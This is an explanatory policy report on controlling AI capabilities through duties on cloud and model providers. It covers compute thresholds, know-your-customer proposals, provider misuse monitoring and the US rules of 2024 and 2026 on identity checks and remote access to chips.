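# Controlling AI capabilities through duties on cloud and model providers: how precise and reversible it is

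## Who runs AI systems, and what they can be required to do

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists of a large file of numbers (the model's parameters, or weights) and software that computes with them. This takes specialised chips, often thousands at a time, and a fairly small group of companies owns the data centres that hold most of the suitable chips. The computing power is usually called "compute". A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, rents out compute from its data centres. A model provider, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude, offers a model to users as a hosted service and keeps the weights on computers it controls.

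Because so much AI use passes through cloud and model providers, a government can control it by placing obligations on them. These obligations may be legal duties or commitments that companies make to governments. They may require a provider to identify its customers, report the largest ones, withhold one capability from some users, or suspend access. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues that this kind of control is more precise than a ban on chip sales and that a provider can suspend access at any time. Whether this is right depends partly on which company has the obligation, because the companies between a user and a chip can observe and control different things.

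### Training, running and counting operations

A model needs compute at two main stages, training and inference. In training, software runs a very large dataset through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Inference means running the trained model, which happens each time somebody sends a request. Training a leading model is one job that occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, while inference consists of many small jobs whose total grows with the number of users. The same chips can do either. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes a customer's rented chips as a compute budget that the customer can use for one big training run, several small ones or serving a finished model.

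The unit of account is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one multiplication or addition of two numbers. FLOP measures a quantity of computation, and FLOP/s (operations per second) measures speed. To estimate what a customer could have computed, a provider multiplies four things:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}$$

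The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the running time and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. The Biden administration's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching this threshold takes around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. (With a round $10^{15}$ FLOP/s per chip, the formula gives about $1.6 \times 10^{26}$, so their estimate leaves some margin above the threshold.) Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so the invoice already contains everything in the formula except utilisation.

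A cloud provider can often guess whether a customer is training a model or running it for users, as well as how much computing power the customer is using. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) points out that a cluster of chips serving users has constant internet traffic, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site.

### One request, from user to chip

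Suppose a security analyst at a bank pastes some code into a review tool and asks where an attacker could get in. The small software firm that built the tool has no model of its own, so the tool sends the code and the question to OpenAI through an API, which lets one company's programs call another's. OpenAI runs them through a model on chips in a data centre that may belong to another company, and the answer comes back the same way.

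The software firm knows who the analyst is. OpenAI knows the firm, and its systems handle the text of the request. OpenAI can tell the analyst apart from the firm's other users only if the firm attaches a stable code to each user's requests. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Safety checks* recommends doing this but doesn't require it.

With that much information, a model provider can restrict access in small steps. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system, scores each request for risk. If a user looks suspect, OpenAI may delay the answer while it runs further checks, and withhold it if the checks fail. If OpenAI is confident of a violation, it can block that user's code. If a firm's risky requests continue after a warning, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI stops the whole firm's access to the model. For its models with strong hacking skills, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes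 temporary suspensions. These apply to one user, after human review and warnings, if the firm supplies user codes, and may apply to the entire firm if it does not. OpenAI concedes that these systems will occasionally flag legitimate security research, and the bank's analyst is the sort of person they would flag. A model provider can also limit a capability to approved customers, which is called gated access, or withdraw the model from everyone.

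A single request often reveals little, though. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. To connect the two, the provider has to keep records. By default OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, but many business customers have come to expect "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps nothing. In 2026 Anthropic ended that option for most buyers of its most capable models and required 30 days' retention. It expected customers to dislike the change, which could lose it business if competitors did not follow. OpenAI responded by testing a system that would send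 it only a narrow safety signal while the customer keeps the data, or the keys to it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* then announced a retreat to a similar arrangement, in which the records will sit in cloud storage that the customer controls. Eligible customers keep zero retention until that system is ready. How much a model provider can see therefore depends partly on the terms it agrees with customers, and so does its ability to meet a duty to detect misuse spread over many conversations.

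A cloud provider that only rents chips to an AI company has much less detailed information, and does not see the analyst or the question. According to Heim and colleagues, it has the customer's name, billing details and IP addresses; the chips ordered and the hours used; power draw and traffic between machines; and sometimes the activity of individual chips. By design, it cannot ordinarily look at the customer's code or data. Customers can fake some of the identity details, but they can hardly fake how many chip-hours they use.

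A cloud provider can control a customer's work only about as precisely as it can see that work. It can close an account, as providers routinely do, or reduce the customer's compute. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a provider could not cut off one particular model and leave the customer's other work running without looking inside that work. Software that guesses the type of job from outside signals might allow more precise control. Classifiers have reached 95% accuracy at telling AI jobs apart across ten model designs, using records of more than 3,000 jobs. But the researchers ran most of those jobs themselves under controlled conditions, and nobody was trying to disguise anything. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator.

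The lowest layer is the chip, which contains counters that record how many instructions it has executed. The data centre's operator can read these counters. The company that made and sold the chip ordinarily cannot see how it is used or switch it off.

### Renting, hosting and owning

The bank's request passed through a model provider and, perhaps, a separate landlord. Other arrangements divide the work differently.

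| Arrangement | Who can read requests | Who can stop one user | Who can stop everyone at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model provider rents its compute | The model provider | The model provider | The model provider, or the cloud provider by closing its account |
| A cloud provider hosts another firm's model | The cloud provider | The cloud provider | The cloud provider |
| One company owns the model and the data centres | That company | That company | That company |

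In the first arrangement, the cloud provider and the model provider each have only half of the information. The cloud provider can enforce an order against the model provider, but its most reliable way to do so is to close the model provider's account, which cuts off the bank and everyone else who uses the model.

In the second arrangement, a cloud company runs models that other firms developed. AWS sells access to such models through Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* explains that it copies the developer's software into accounts that AWS runs and the developer cannot enter, so the developer gets no logs, prompts or answers. Anthropic states that its policies for the most capable models "follow the model" onto such platforms, and it extended the new retention terms to zero-retention customers who come through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. But AWS does the monitoring on Bedrock.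 According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. AWS does not pass them on to Anthropic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that AWS may suspend a customer's access to any model or to the whole service. For purposes of control, AWS is therefore the model provider for this traffic. A law that required only "the developer" to monitor requests would apply to a company that could comply only through its contract with AWS.

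A company that owns both the cloud and model layers, as Google does, or that uses its data centres mainly for itself, as Meta does, can see the most about how its AI systems are used and can cut off access at either layer. It also has no outside cloud provider that could report it or refuse it service. Heim and colleagues insist that such a company should not escape obligations by classing its compute as internal. Egan and Heim more tentatively suggested that it could be desirable for large technology companies to keep records of their own compute use, and thought the US government would probably need new legal authority to require this.

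### Selling a chip and renting it out

The argument for working through providers grew out of a gap in US export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods or technology can go to certain countries. From October 2022 the controls restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent access to those chips through the cloud. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained in 2023 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, regarded cloud computing as a service and so outside them. One bill in Congress proposed to forbid these rentals too.

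Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban and saw the gap as an opportunity. They argued that once a chip has been exported, the seller can't retract it or control its end use, and a buyer can combine individually harmless chips into a system large enough to matter. This makes export controls "blunt by necessity". A customer who rents computing power, by contrast, gets it only from moment to moment, so the provider can shut off access at any stage. The provider also knows how much each customer uses, so a government can restrict only the few heaviest users and tighten or loosen the restriction as circumstances change. Egan and Heim proposed building on this with know-your-customer checks, in which providers verify who their large customers are.

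The claim is that access to computing can be controlled by quantity and suspended at any time. Egan and Heim were writing about developing the most capable models and left running them for later work. The precision they had in mind concerns the amount of computing. A provider can't tell from chip-hours whether a language model is for hospitals or an army, and Egan and Heim acknowledge in an appendix that privacy terms prevent providers from seeing in detail what customers are doing.

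The argument that control through cloud providers is precise is strong when the comparison is with controls on hardware sales. In March 2024 Heim, Anderljung and Belfield called compute governance "often a blunt tool", because it acts so far upstream of any harm. The two judgements are compatible, because a cloud provider can restrict use more precisely than an export ban can, but much less precisely than a model provider, which can read the request. The usual case for obligations on model providers borrows Egan and Heim's reasoning, because a provider that keeps a model on its own computers can also stop supplying it. That case also needs separate evidence about how well providers judge what they read.

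### Precision, coverage, reversibility and stakes

A restriction is precise to the extent that it stops the use it targets and leaves all other use alone. Suppose the code-review tool has 5,000 users, one of whom is planning a break-in. If the software firm sends OpenAI a code for each user, OpenAI can block that one person; otherwise, it may have to suspend all 5,000. A classifier that never flagged that person would also be imprecise, even if it never wrongly flagged anyone else.

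A second measure, coverage, is the share of the targeted use that runs on providers bound by the obligation. Even a perfectly precise restriction fails if most of that use happens elsewhere. If the bound providers host 70% of it, the rule leaves 30% untouched, and more once restricted users start moving to another provider, their own hardware or another model (displacement). A threshold based on training compute can also leave a gap in coverage. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield give the example of AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose training took fewer than $10^{23}$ operations. A threshold of $10^{26}$ would be more than a thousand times too high to catch a dangerous specialised model of that size, and one low enough to catch it would be less precise because it would also catch many harmless models.

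Reversibility is how quickly and fully a provider or government can restore the earlier state after a restriction. It varies even among OpenAI's own restrictions. A suspension under its cybersecurity checks lasts seven days, and customers who think it was a mistake can ask for it to end sooner. OpenAI also introduced checks with GPT-5, which currently cover risky biology and chemistry. If it blocks a user identifier under these checks, the block stays, because OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". Such blocks could be made reversible, but someone would have to build and staff a process for lifting them, and OpenAI has not done so.

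If an obligation is wrong, misused or badly carried out, the harm depends on how much use is lost and for how long. Mistakenly suspending 100 users for a week loses 700 user-days, while mistakenly taking a service with 100,000 users offline for an hour loses about 4,200. The loss can therefore be large even when the mistake is reversed quickly. A big provider offers a government more coverage, but a single mistake there can also affect more users.

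### What a suspension cannot take back

As Egan and Heim point out, a cloud provider can cut off a customer's computing power by closing its account, whereas an exported chip keeps working for its owner. But a company that has spent three months training a model on rented chips can copy the weights to its own disks. Suspending its account would then prevent the next training run, but the company would keep the finished model.

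Access to a hosted model also has effects that remain after the provider revokes it, even though the weights never move. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic alleged that the purpose was distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. If the allegation is accurate, closing the accounts ends the collection, but the answers already collected remain usable as training data. Closing an account also doesn't remove a person's knowledge of how to get into a particular network, or undo the damage done once inside.

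Refusals are different, because a provider that has wrongly refused somebody can usually restore access, sometimes within minutes. The customer has still lost the time, however. If OpenAI suspends the bank's analyst for seven days while an intruder is in the bank's systems, she gets her tool back only after the week in which she needed it. Some customers will not return when access is restored. Egan and Heim opposed the blanket rental ban partly because they expected it to push China towards its own chips or towards access elsewhere, and lifting the ban later would not undo that.

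Wrongly granting access may do permanent harm within hours, while wrongly refusing it does more harm each day the refusal lasts. This is an argument for refusing first and reviewing afterwards. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield limit that approach to harms too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards, and they prefer to penalize most misuse after it happens. Even within those limits, the argument holds only if refusals are narrow and short and someone has both the power and a reason to lift them.

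## Proposals to make cloud providers identify and report large AI customers

A government has to know that a customer exists before it can tell a provider to refuse them. In 2023, when Egan and Heim wrote their paper, no US law required cloud providers to verify who was renting their most powerful chips. Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme modelled on the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious activity. The US government proposed a version of it as a federal rule in January 2024.

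### From a threshold to a government response

The scheme limits in-depth checks to customers above a threshold, because checking every customer would overwhelm a regulator with files on people who could never train a leading model. Egan and Heim defined the threshold as a total number of operations and suggested starting at the level used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the most capable models of the time. Only a handful of models had reached that level.

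Suppose the threshold is $10^{26}$ operations, the figure in the 2023 executive order, and a company wants to get there in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about $0.989 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second in a number format commonly used for training. If the company reaches 40% of that speed in practice, it needs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.989 \times 10^{15} \times 0.40 \times 7.776 \times 10^{6}} \approx 32{,}500 \text{ chips}$$

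Heim and colleagues' estimate of 60,000 chips is higher than this number partly because they assume lower utilisation, but at 34% the same formula still gives only about 38,000. Even a cluster of 32,500 chips is easy to notice, because it would use 70 million chip-hours, costing $140 million at an assumed price of $2 each. Egan and Heim point out that customers usually negotiate orders of this size with a sales team, and that chips are scarce enough that customers have to request them in advance. In most cases, then, the provider knows about the order before computing starts. For the remaining cases, Egan and Heim propose warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, which in this example would come on days 45 and 72. A customer who reaches the threshold before completing the checks would lose access.

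The identity check is much like the one a bank does when a company opens an account. The provider collects proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers. It also identifies the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company) and records their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers. It checks these details against official registries, asks in general terms what the computing power is for, and may look into anyone the customer sublets it to.

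The provider then keeps records of whom it served and whom it turned away, and watches for changes in use. A customer who said it would be running a finished model, for example, might start using its chips in a way that looks more like training. Most of this information would stay with the provider. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile, which might include:

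- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US goods;
- strong links to a country of concern, through owners, board members, internet addresses or large data transfers;
- unclear funding;
- a request for much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

Some of these signs are crude. A senior manager's affiliation with a research institution in the wrong country could count towards a report, and the last criterion would flag any American company that tried to build a model much larger than its rivals'. But a large part of the scheme's appeal is that a mistaken report harms the customer far less than a mistaken suspension, provided that officials investigate before they act.

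The last step is the government's response. Egan and Heim wanted a new Commerce Department unit that could direct a provider to pause or stop serving a customer who violated the scheme. They also wanted export rules to require a licence before a provider could supply above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List. They wanted real penalties for providers because few banks complied with the duty to report large transactions from 1972 to 1985, when US regulators did not enforce it. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports and to more evasion by customers.

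### Four jobs for a provider

Heim and colleagues made the KYC scheme part of a larger plan that would give cloud providers four roles. One role is securer, in which a provider would protect its customers' models from theft. This matters for reversibility because nobody can recall stolen weights. They judged that a customer who follows good practice with a security-conscious provider is adequately protected against opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not against state-backed hacking groups.

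As a record keeper, the provider would keep information it mostly collects already, so that investigators could later trace a harmful system to whoever trained it. As a verifier, it would check what customers claim about themselves and their work. As an enforcer, it would refuse, reduce or end access, and some later bills would require it to slow or stop a model. Heim and colleagues insist on separating enforcement from verification, because a government may want to act on intelligence the provider has never seen, and may prefer to deal with a violation without cutting off compute. They also expect that providers would often keep their records to themselves until an existing legal power, such as a warrant, requires them to hand something over.

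The verifier's role is the most demanding because the provider has to draw conclusions about work it can't inspect, though it has some useful signals.

| What the provider observes | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The number and type of chips, and how fast the links between them are | Whether the customer could train a very large model | Whether the customer is doing so |
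| Chip-hours on the bill | The most computation the customer can have done | How the total divides between jobs |
| Tens of thousands of chips in steady use, with regular traffic between them and little to the internet | A large training run | What data the model learns from and what it is for |
| Constant traffic to and from the internet | A model that is serving users | Who the users are and what they ask |

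Heim and colleagues describe how a provider might combine these signals. The provider would list the few chip configurations it sells that can train a leading model efficiently, and record what different kinds of job look like on each. A customer ordering one of those configurations would have to pass an identity check and declare what it plans to run. Software would compare the declaration with the outside signals, and staff would follow up when the result was unclear.

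A customer's total compute use is the easiest part to establish, but it is only an upper limit on the size of any one job. Egan and Heim note that developers typically run many experiments before and around the main training run, so total use may be two to four times what the final model took. A customer with $10^{26}$ operations on its account may therefore have trained a model with only a quarter of that. A company that serves a popular model to the public could use as much without training anything. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less than the threshold or clearly more. That was reasonable for training in 2023, but they did not account for large services that only run finished models.

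Unless the provider looks at a customer's code and data, it can't tell which dataset the customer used, how the model is designed or whether the developer carried out a particular safety test. It also can't learn much about a small harmful job. For example, someone could download a finished model and run it for a day on a single server with eight H100s, looking for ways into a hospital's network. At 40% utilisation that takes about $2.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations, less than one part in 350,000 of the threshold, and the provider's records wouldn't distinguish it from a student's project. Egan and Heim mention existing models that need little compute and still raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and they leave such risks to other safeguards. The scheme covers the development of very large models on rented chips well, but it covers almost none of the misuse of finished ones.

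### Ageing thresholds, split orders and encrypted chips

A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. Egan and Heim cited estimates that the compute used to train AI models was doubling every six to twelve months. At one doubling a year, a developer whose training runs use a quarter of the threshold today would reach it in two years, so the scheme would cover more and more companies that are far from the frontier. Better algorithms also let developers build models with the same abilities using fewer operations, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. Egan and Heim propose reviewing the threshold regularly and moving it up or down.

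Choosing a sensible threshold is difficult even at the start. The 2023 executive order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a capacity above $10^{20}$ operations per second and fast internal links. The 32,500 H100s in the example have a combined peak of about $3.2 \times 10^{19}$, less than a third of that, so their owner could complete a reportable training run in 90 days without having to report the cluster. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the cluster threshold would miss some facilities capable of training the most advanced models, though they thought it useful for finding the biggest companies.

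Customers can also split their work to avoid being reported. When banks had to start reporting cash transactions above $10,000, some customers began to break up larger sums. An AI developer could similarly divide $10^{26}$ operations equally among four cloud companies. Each would see $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, too few to trigger even the 50% warning.

How well this works depends on how the developer splits the job. If it uses all 32,500 chips at one company for three weeks, then copies the half-trained model to the next company and continues there, each provider will still see a very large cluster. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to look at the rate of computation as well as the running total, since a customer using that many chips is worth checking however briefly it stays. If the developer instead uses about 8,000 chips at each of four companies at the same time, the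 rate at each one looks ordinary too. Splitting the job this way is technically difficult, because training works best when all the chips share very fast connections, which separate companies' data centres don't normally have. A scheme that relies on this difficulty will weaken as developers learn to train across distant sites.

The more direct remedy is for providers to share information about their customers. US antitrust law may restrict competitors from doing this, but Egan and Heim were encouraged that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had said a well-designed system for sharing cyber threat information was unlikely to be a problem. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. This fails if a customer signs up with each provider under a different company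 name. The providers would then have to match the people behind the companies, which is one reason the scheme needs information on beneficial owners.

A third difficulty is encryption. Cloud providers now sell "confidential computing", in which part of a chip processes data in a sealed area that the provider can't enter. A provider that has sold this service can't inspect the work even if a government orders it to. It can still apply the threshold, because it has to count chip-hours to charge for them, but learning anything beyond the quantity becomes harder. Heim and colleagues see an opportunity in the same technology, since the sealed area can also produce proof of a single fact, such as the result of a safety test, without revealing anything else about the job. But they concede that nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use, and the customer has to cooperate. A customer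 with something to hide will not volunteer the proof, so the method is useful only if the provider or the law requires it as a condition of service.

### The rule proposed in January 2024

The US government's version combined two presidential orders. Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed in January 2021, was about foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators arrive. The October 2023 order on AI added the training of large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed regulations to carry out both. In a statement from the bureau, its head, Alan Estevez, presented the proposal as a way to stop "foreign malicious cyber actors" from using American cloud infrastructure against the United States.

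This origin explains why the identity checks had no compute threshold. They would have applied to "infrastructure as a service", which BIS defined widely enough to include a small rented web server, a free trial and services that speed up or reroute internet traffic. Providers would have collected every customer's name, address, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. They would have had to verify the identity only of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, and could have chosen any method that gave them a "reasonable belief" about who those customers and owners were. They would have kept the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account.

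A beneficial owner was anyone who had "substantial control" over the customer or owned at least 25% of it. A buyer who wanted to stay hidden could avoid the ownership test by keeping every stake below 25%. If four investors each held 24% of a company and a fifth held 4%, the test would identify none of them. They would then count as beneficial owners only if they had substantial control, a term on which BIS was still asking for comments.

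The proposal also covered resellers, companies that rent cloud capacity and sell it on. American resellers would have had the same duties as other providers. A US provider could have dealt with a foreign reseller only if the reseller checked its customers' identities, and would have had to end the relationship within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller wasn't doing so. The definition of a provider did not include foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies. BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, depending on how many telecommunications resellers also sold cloud services.

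The second part of the proposal was much narrower and concerned training runs. A provider would have had to report a foreign customer's transaction if it resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have contained the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run. BIS left the technical definition of such a model to later interpretive notices, which it could update as the technology changed. This partly addressed the problem of thresholds becoming outdated. Deliberately avoiding the facts would not have exempted a provider, because BIS counted that as knowledge. In BIS's example, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. If the investor has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a model of this kind, it must report the transaction.

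Neither part would have given the government a general power to stop the training. As Heim and colleagues noted, a provider could report a foreign customer's run and then keep serving that customer, even if the model might be misused later. The Commerce Secretary could have cut off access only for foreign persons with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or of supplying cloud services to those who engage in it, and for countries with a significant number of such people. The country power was blunt because it allowed the Secretary to prohibit accounts for anyone located there, although the Secretary would first have had to consider the effect on legitimate business.

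Such a decision would not have taken effect quickly either. Under the proposal, providers would not have had to act on it until 180 days after the Secretary issued it, and it would have expired after 365 days unless the Secretary published a finding that it was still necessary. Egan and Heim are right that a provider can technically shut off access at any stage, but a government that works through published rules, with notice and consultation, may take half a year to use that ability. The delay protects customers from a hasty mistake, but a 90-day training run could finish before providers had to act. The automatic expiry is a better safeguard, because the Secretary would have to justify keeping the restriction.

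### Who loses privacy

BIS had asked for comments on the identity checks in 2021 and received 21 responses. Many commenters wanted wide record-keeping duties. Some warned that skilled attackers would evade any identity check, or that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries if the US government threatened to cut them off. Heim and colleagues distance themselves from the requirement to verify every foreign customer. They report that critics considered it ineffective against cyber threats, harmful to privacy and bad for American cloud companies. They defend only the narrower scheme, which covers the few companies that use enough compute to train a leading model.

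They add that European data protection law protects individuals much more than companies. This limits the number of people affected, but the checks that Egan and Heim propose would still leave a provider holding the home addresses and birth dates of directors and owners. BIS left national identification numbers out of its proposal as unduly burdensome and unnecessary, and would have let only staff with a need to know see the records.

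Access to a customer's work raises more serious legal concerns than access to account records. The US Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable government searches, but in *United States v. Miller* (1976) the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer could not invoke it to protect the bank's own records of his account. Names, payments and chip-hours look a lot like bank records. The Court limited that reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company, even though the company had collected the data for its own purposes. A customer's code, training data and conversations with a model are more revealing than an invoice, and a law that made providers search them on the government's behalf would probably be challenged in court. Extending the duties from foreign to American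 customers, as Heim and colleagues suggest, would strengthen such a challenge, since foreigners abroad have a much weaker claim to the amendment's protection.

Both papers avoid most of this difficulty by relying on information that providers already hold for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues call direct access to customers' code and data "not acceptable" as a way to verify. Egan and Heim cite Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI and expect the industry to resist anything that seriously affects privacy.

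### What became of the proposal

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI, including the instruction behind the training-run reports. Order 13984, the basis for the identity checks, survived, and a March 2026 US government notice on GovInfo still lists it among the measures against malicious cyber activity. A new administration rule on identity checks would therefore not need a new order, but the AI reports would need some other legal basis.

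It is less clear what happened to the proposed rule. In February 2026, FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks federal rules, still listed it as a proposal with no final version. This is thin evidence because the site had not loaded the rule's text, and BIS may have finished or withdrawn the proposal later in the year.

BIS meanwhile approached the same customers through export controls. In May 2025 it issued a policy statement about companies that supply advanced chips to data centres, as summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. If a data centre would use the chips to train AI models for firms headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, the supplier should treat this as a red flag for a possible prohibited military-intelligence or weapons use.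 This gave suppliers a reason to ask about the data centre's customers. The customer checks that BIS adopted in November 2026 also concern data centres abroad, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

Without such checks, a customer can use an intermediary to rent chips it is not allowed to buy. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University, in southern China, had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account to use servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. US rules prevented the university from buying those chips, but renting them was lawful, and it did so through a Chinese company called Yunda Technology. Journalists discovered the rental by reading public tender documents, so they could not have found a similar rental this way if the buyer did not publish its tenders.

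The two proposals would have treated this customer differently. At $2 per chip-hour, $28,000 pays for about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, one five-thousandth of $10^{26}$, so Egan and Heim's scheme would not have covered the rental. They intended this, because they did not think a Chinese organisation's use of a few advanced chips was a strategic concern. Under the 2024 proposal, AWS would have had to make sure that Yunda verified the university's identity and kept a record of it. The rental could then have gone ahead, and it was far too small to train a large model, so nobody would have had to report it to the government.

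## The US rule of November 2026 on renting AI chips abroad

Shenzhen University could lawfully rent chips that it could not buy, because BIS did not regard renting out computing power as an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS confirmed in 2014. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the reasoning that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The customer gets only the results of the computation.

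In November 2026 BIS largely abandoned this position for advanced AI chips outside the United States. It posted an interim final rule on the 16th, which took effect on the 19th. An interim final rule binds companies while the public can still comment on it, in this case until 19 January 2027. Unlike the customer checks that BIS proposed in 2024, this rule is in force.

### How the rental market grew

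In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the previous year's limits on chip sales. Sellers now needed a licence to send advanced chips even to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), the 2023 rule did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold their computing power to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the ten biggest importers of AI chips.

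*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, describes some of the Chinese customers. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Chinese customers have reserved much of that region's new capacity under five- to seven-year contracts.

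The Biden administration took some limited steps against these rentals in its last week. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and for the weights of some closed models. Two days before companies were due to comply on 15 May 2025, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced the end of the rule, but BIS did not formally remove it from the regulations until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that in the meantime companies could not be sure which of its provisions still applied. As late as May 2026, BIS had to confirm that the 2023 licence requirement still covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to CM Trade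 Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to BIS's press release (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that Commerce might have held back to protect relations with Beijing, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

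### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Under the rule's main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". Restricted companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

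TPP, total processing performance, is the BIS measure of a chip's power:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{peak speed in trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It does about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, so a restricted company crosses the threshold with its 758th H100. The National Law Review calculates that it takes 334 of the newer B200s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

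At 40% utilisation, the time that 758 H100s need for a training run of $10^{24}$ operations is

$$\frac{10^{24}}{758 \times 0.9895 \times 10^{15} \times 0.40} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 39 \text{ days}$$

They would need more than ten years to perform $10^{26}$ operations, the level at which the 2023 executive order required reports. The same calculation for the two rentals that Tan describes roughly indicates the range above the threshold, assuming that INF Tech's Blackwell chips are B200s.

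| Rented chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Time for $10^{24}$ operations | Time for $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 12 million | 1 | 39 days | 10.6 years |
| 2,300 B200s (INF Tech) | 83 million | 7 | 5.6 days | 1.5 years |
| 15,000 B200s (Tencent) | 540 million | 45 | 21 hours | 86 days |

Only the Tencent rental is large enough to train a model at the $10^{26}$ level in a few months. The rule therefore applies to many companies that are far from the frontier. At $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $1.1 million a month. A mid-sized company that adapts existing models, trains specialised ones or runs a finished model for its customers could afford that. The threshold is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy in a year without a licence.

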